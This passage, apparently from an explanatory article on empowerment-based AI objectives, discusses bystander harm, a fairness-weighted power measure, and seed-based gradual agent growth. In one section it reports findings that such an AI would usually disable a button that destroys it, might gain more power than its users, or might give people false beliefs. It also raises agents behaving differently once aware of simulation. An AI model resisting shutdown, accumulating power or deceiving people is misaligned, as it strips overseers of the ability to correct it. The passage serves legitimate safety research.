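In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not help the user. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward.

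A sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's loss of everything. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that prevents this. They base each person's power on the goals that person could attain, and then combine the results:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,\zeta},\qquad P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $C_{h,g}$ is the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$, with a discount for delay. ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably, and ξ sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. Suppose ξ is 1 and Anna and Ben have 1 bit of power each, so that $P$ is 0. If an AI took Ben's only bit and raised Anna to 10 bits, their total power would rise from 2 bits to 10, but $P$ would fall slightly below 0 and would stay below 0 however much more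 power Anna gained.

Heitzig and Potham used simple mathematical models to analyse how an AI with this objective would behave. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, and in one example, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it would ask once. It would usually let people pause it, unless they were too likely to pause it or depended on it too much. But it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help.

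An AI may therefore still resist shutdown even when its objective gives no weight to its own options. Cannell considers *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, useful only if its objective is wrong, but that is when people would most need to be able to shut it down. Heitzig and Potham also suspect that such an AI might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people achieve their goals.

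### Growing an agent gradually

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought that giving AI a long childhood could make it safer. According to *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016), he doubted that designers could prove in advance that a self-improving agent would behave well. They can't describe the world completely or foresee every situation, and a proof about a controlled environment may not apply outside it.

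His alternative starts with a small amount of code, called a seed, and lets the agent grow through experience and teaching. The agent changes itself in small, reversible steps, keeping only the changes that work in practice. Teachers test what it has understood before moving on. If it fails, they can repeat the lesson or return to the design. This gives them time to correct its behaviour while it is still too weak to do much damage. Steunebrink acknowledged that this requires a great deal of in-person work, and that researchers still had to develop ways to teach and test ethical values.

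This plan adds teachers who can notice what the agent is coming to value, which the basic proposal lacks because its agent learns only by prediction, learning progress and empowerment. But the plan works only if early lessons last, and if they do, an early drive for control may last too. Teachers would also have to recognise a bad motive from the agent's behaviour, which Cannell expects to be very difficult in a capable agent.

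Cannell's simulated worlds would allow more severe tests than a classroom, but the agents in them would have to not know about computers or simulation. Byrnes supports such tests as an extra layer of protection, but warns that an agent that behaves well without those concepts may behave differently once it has them.
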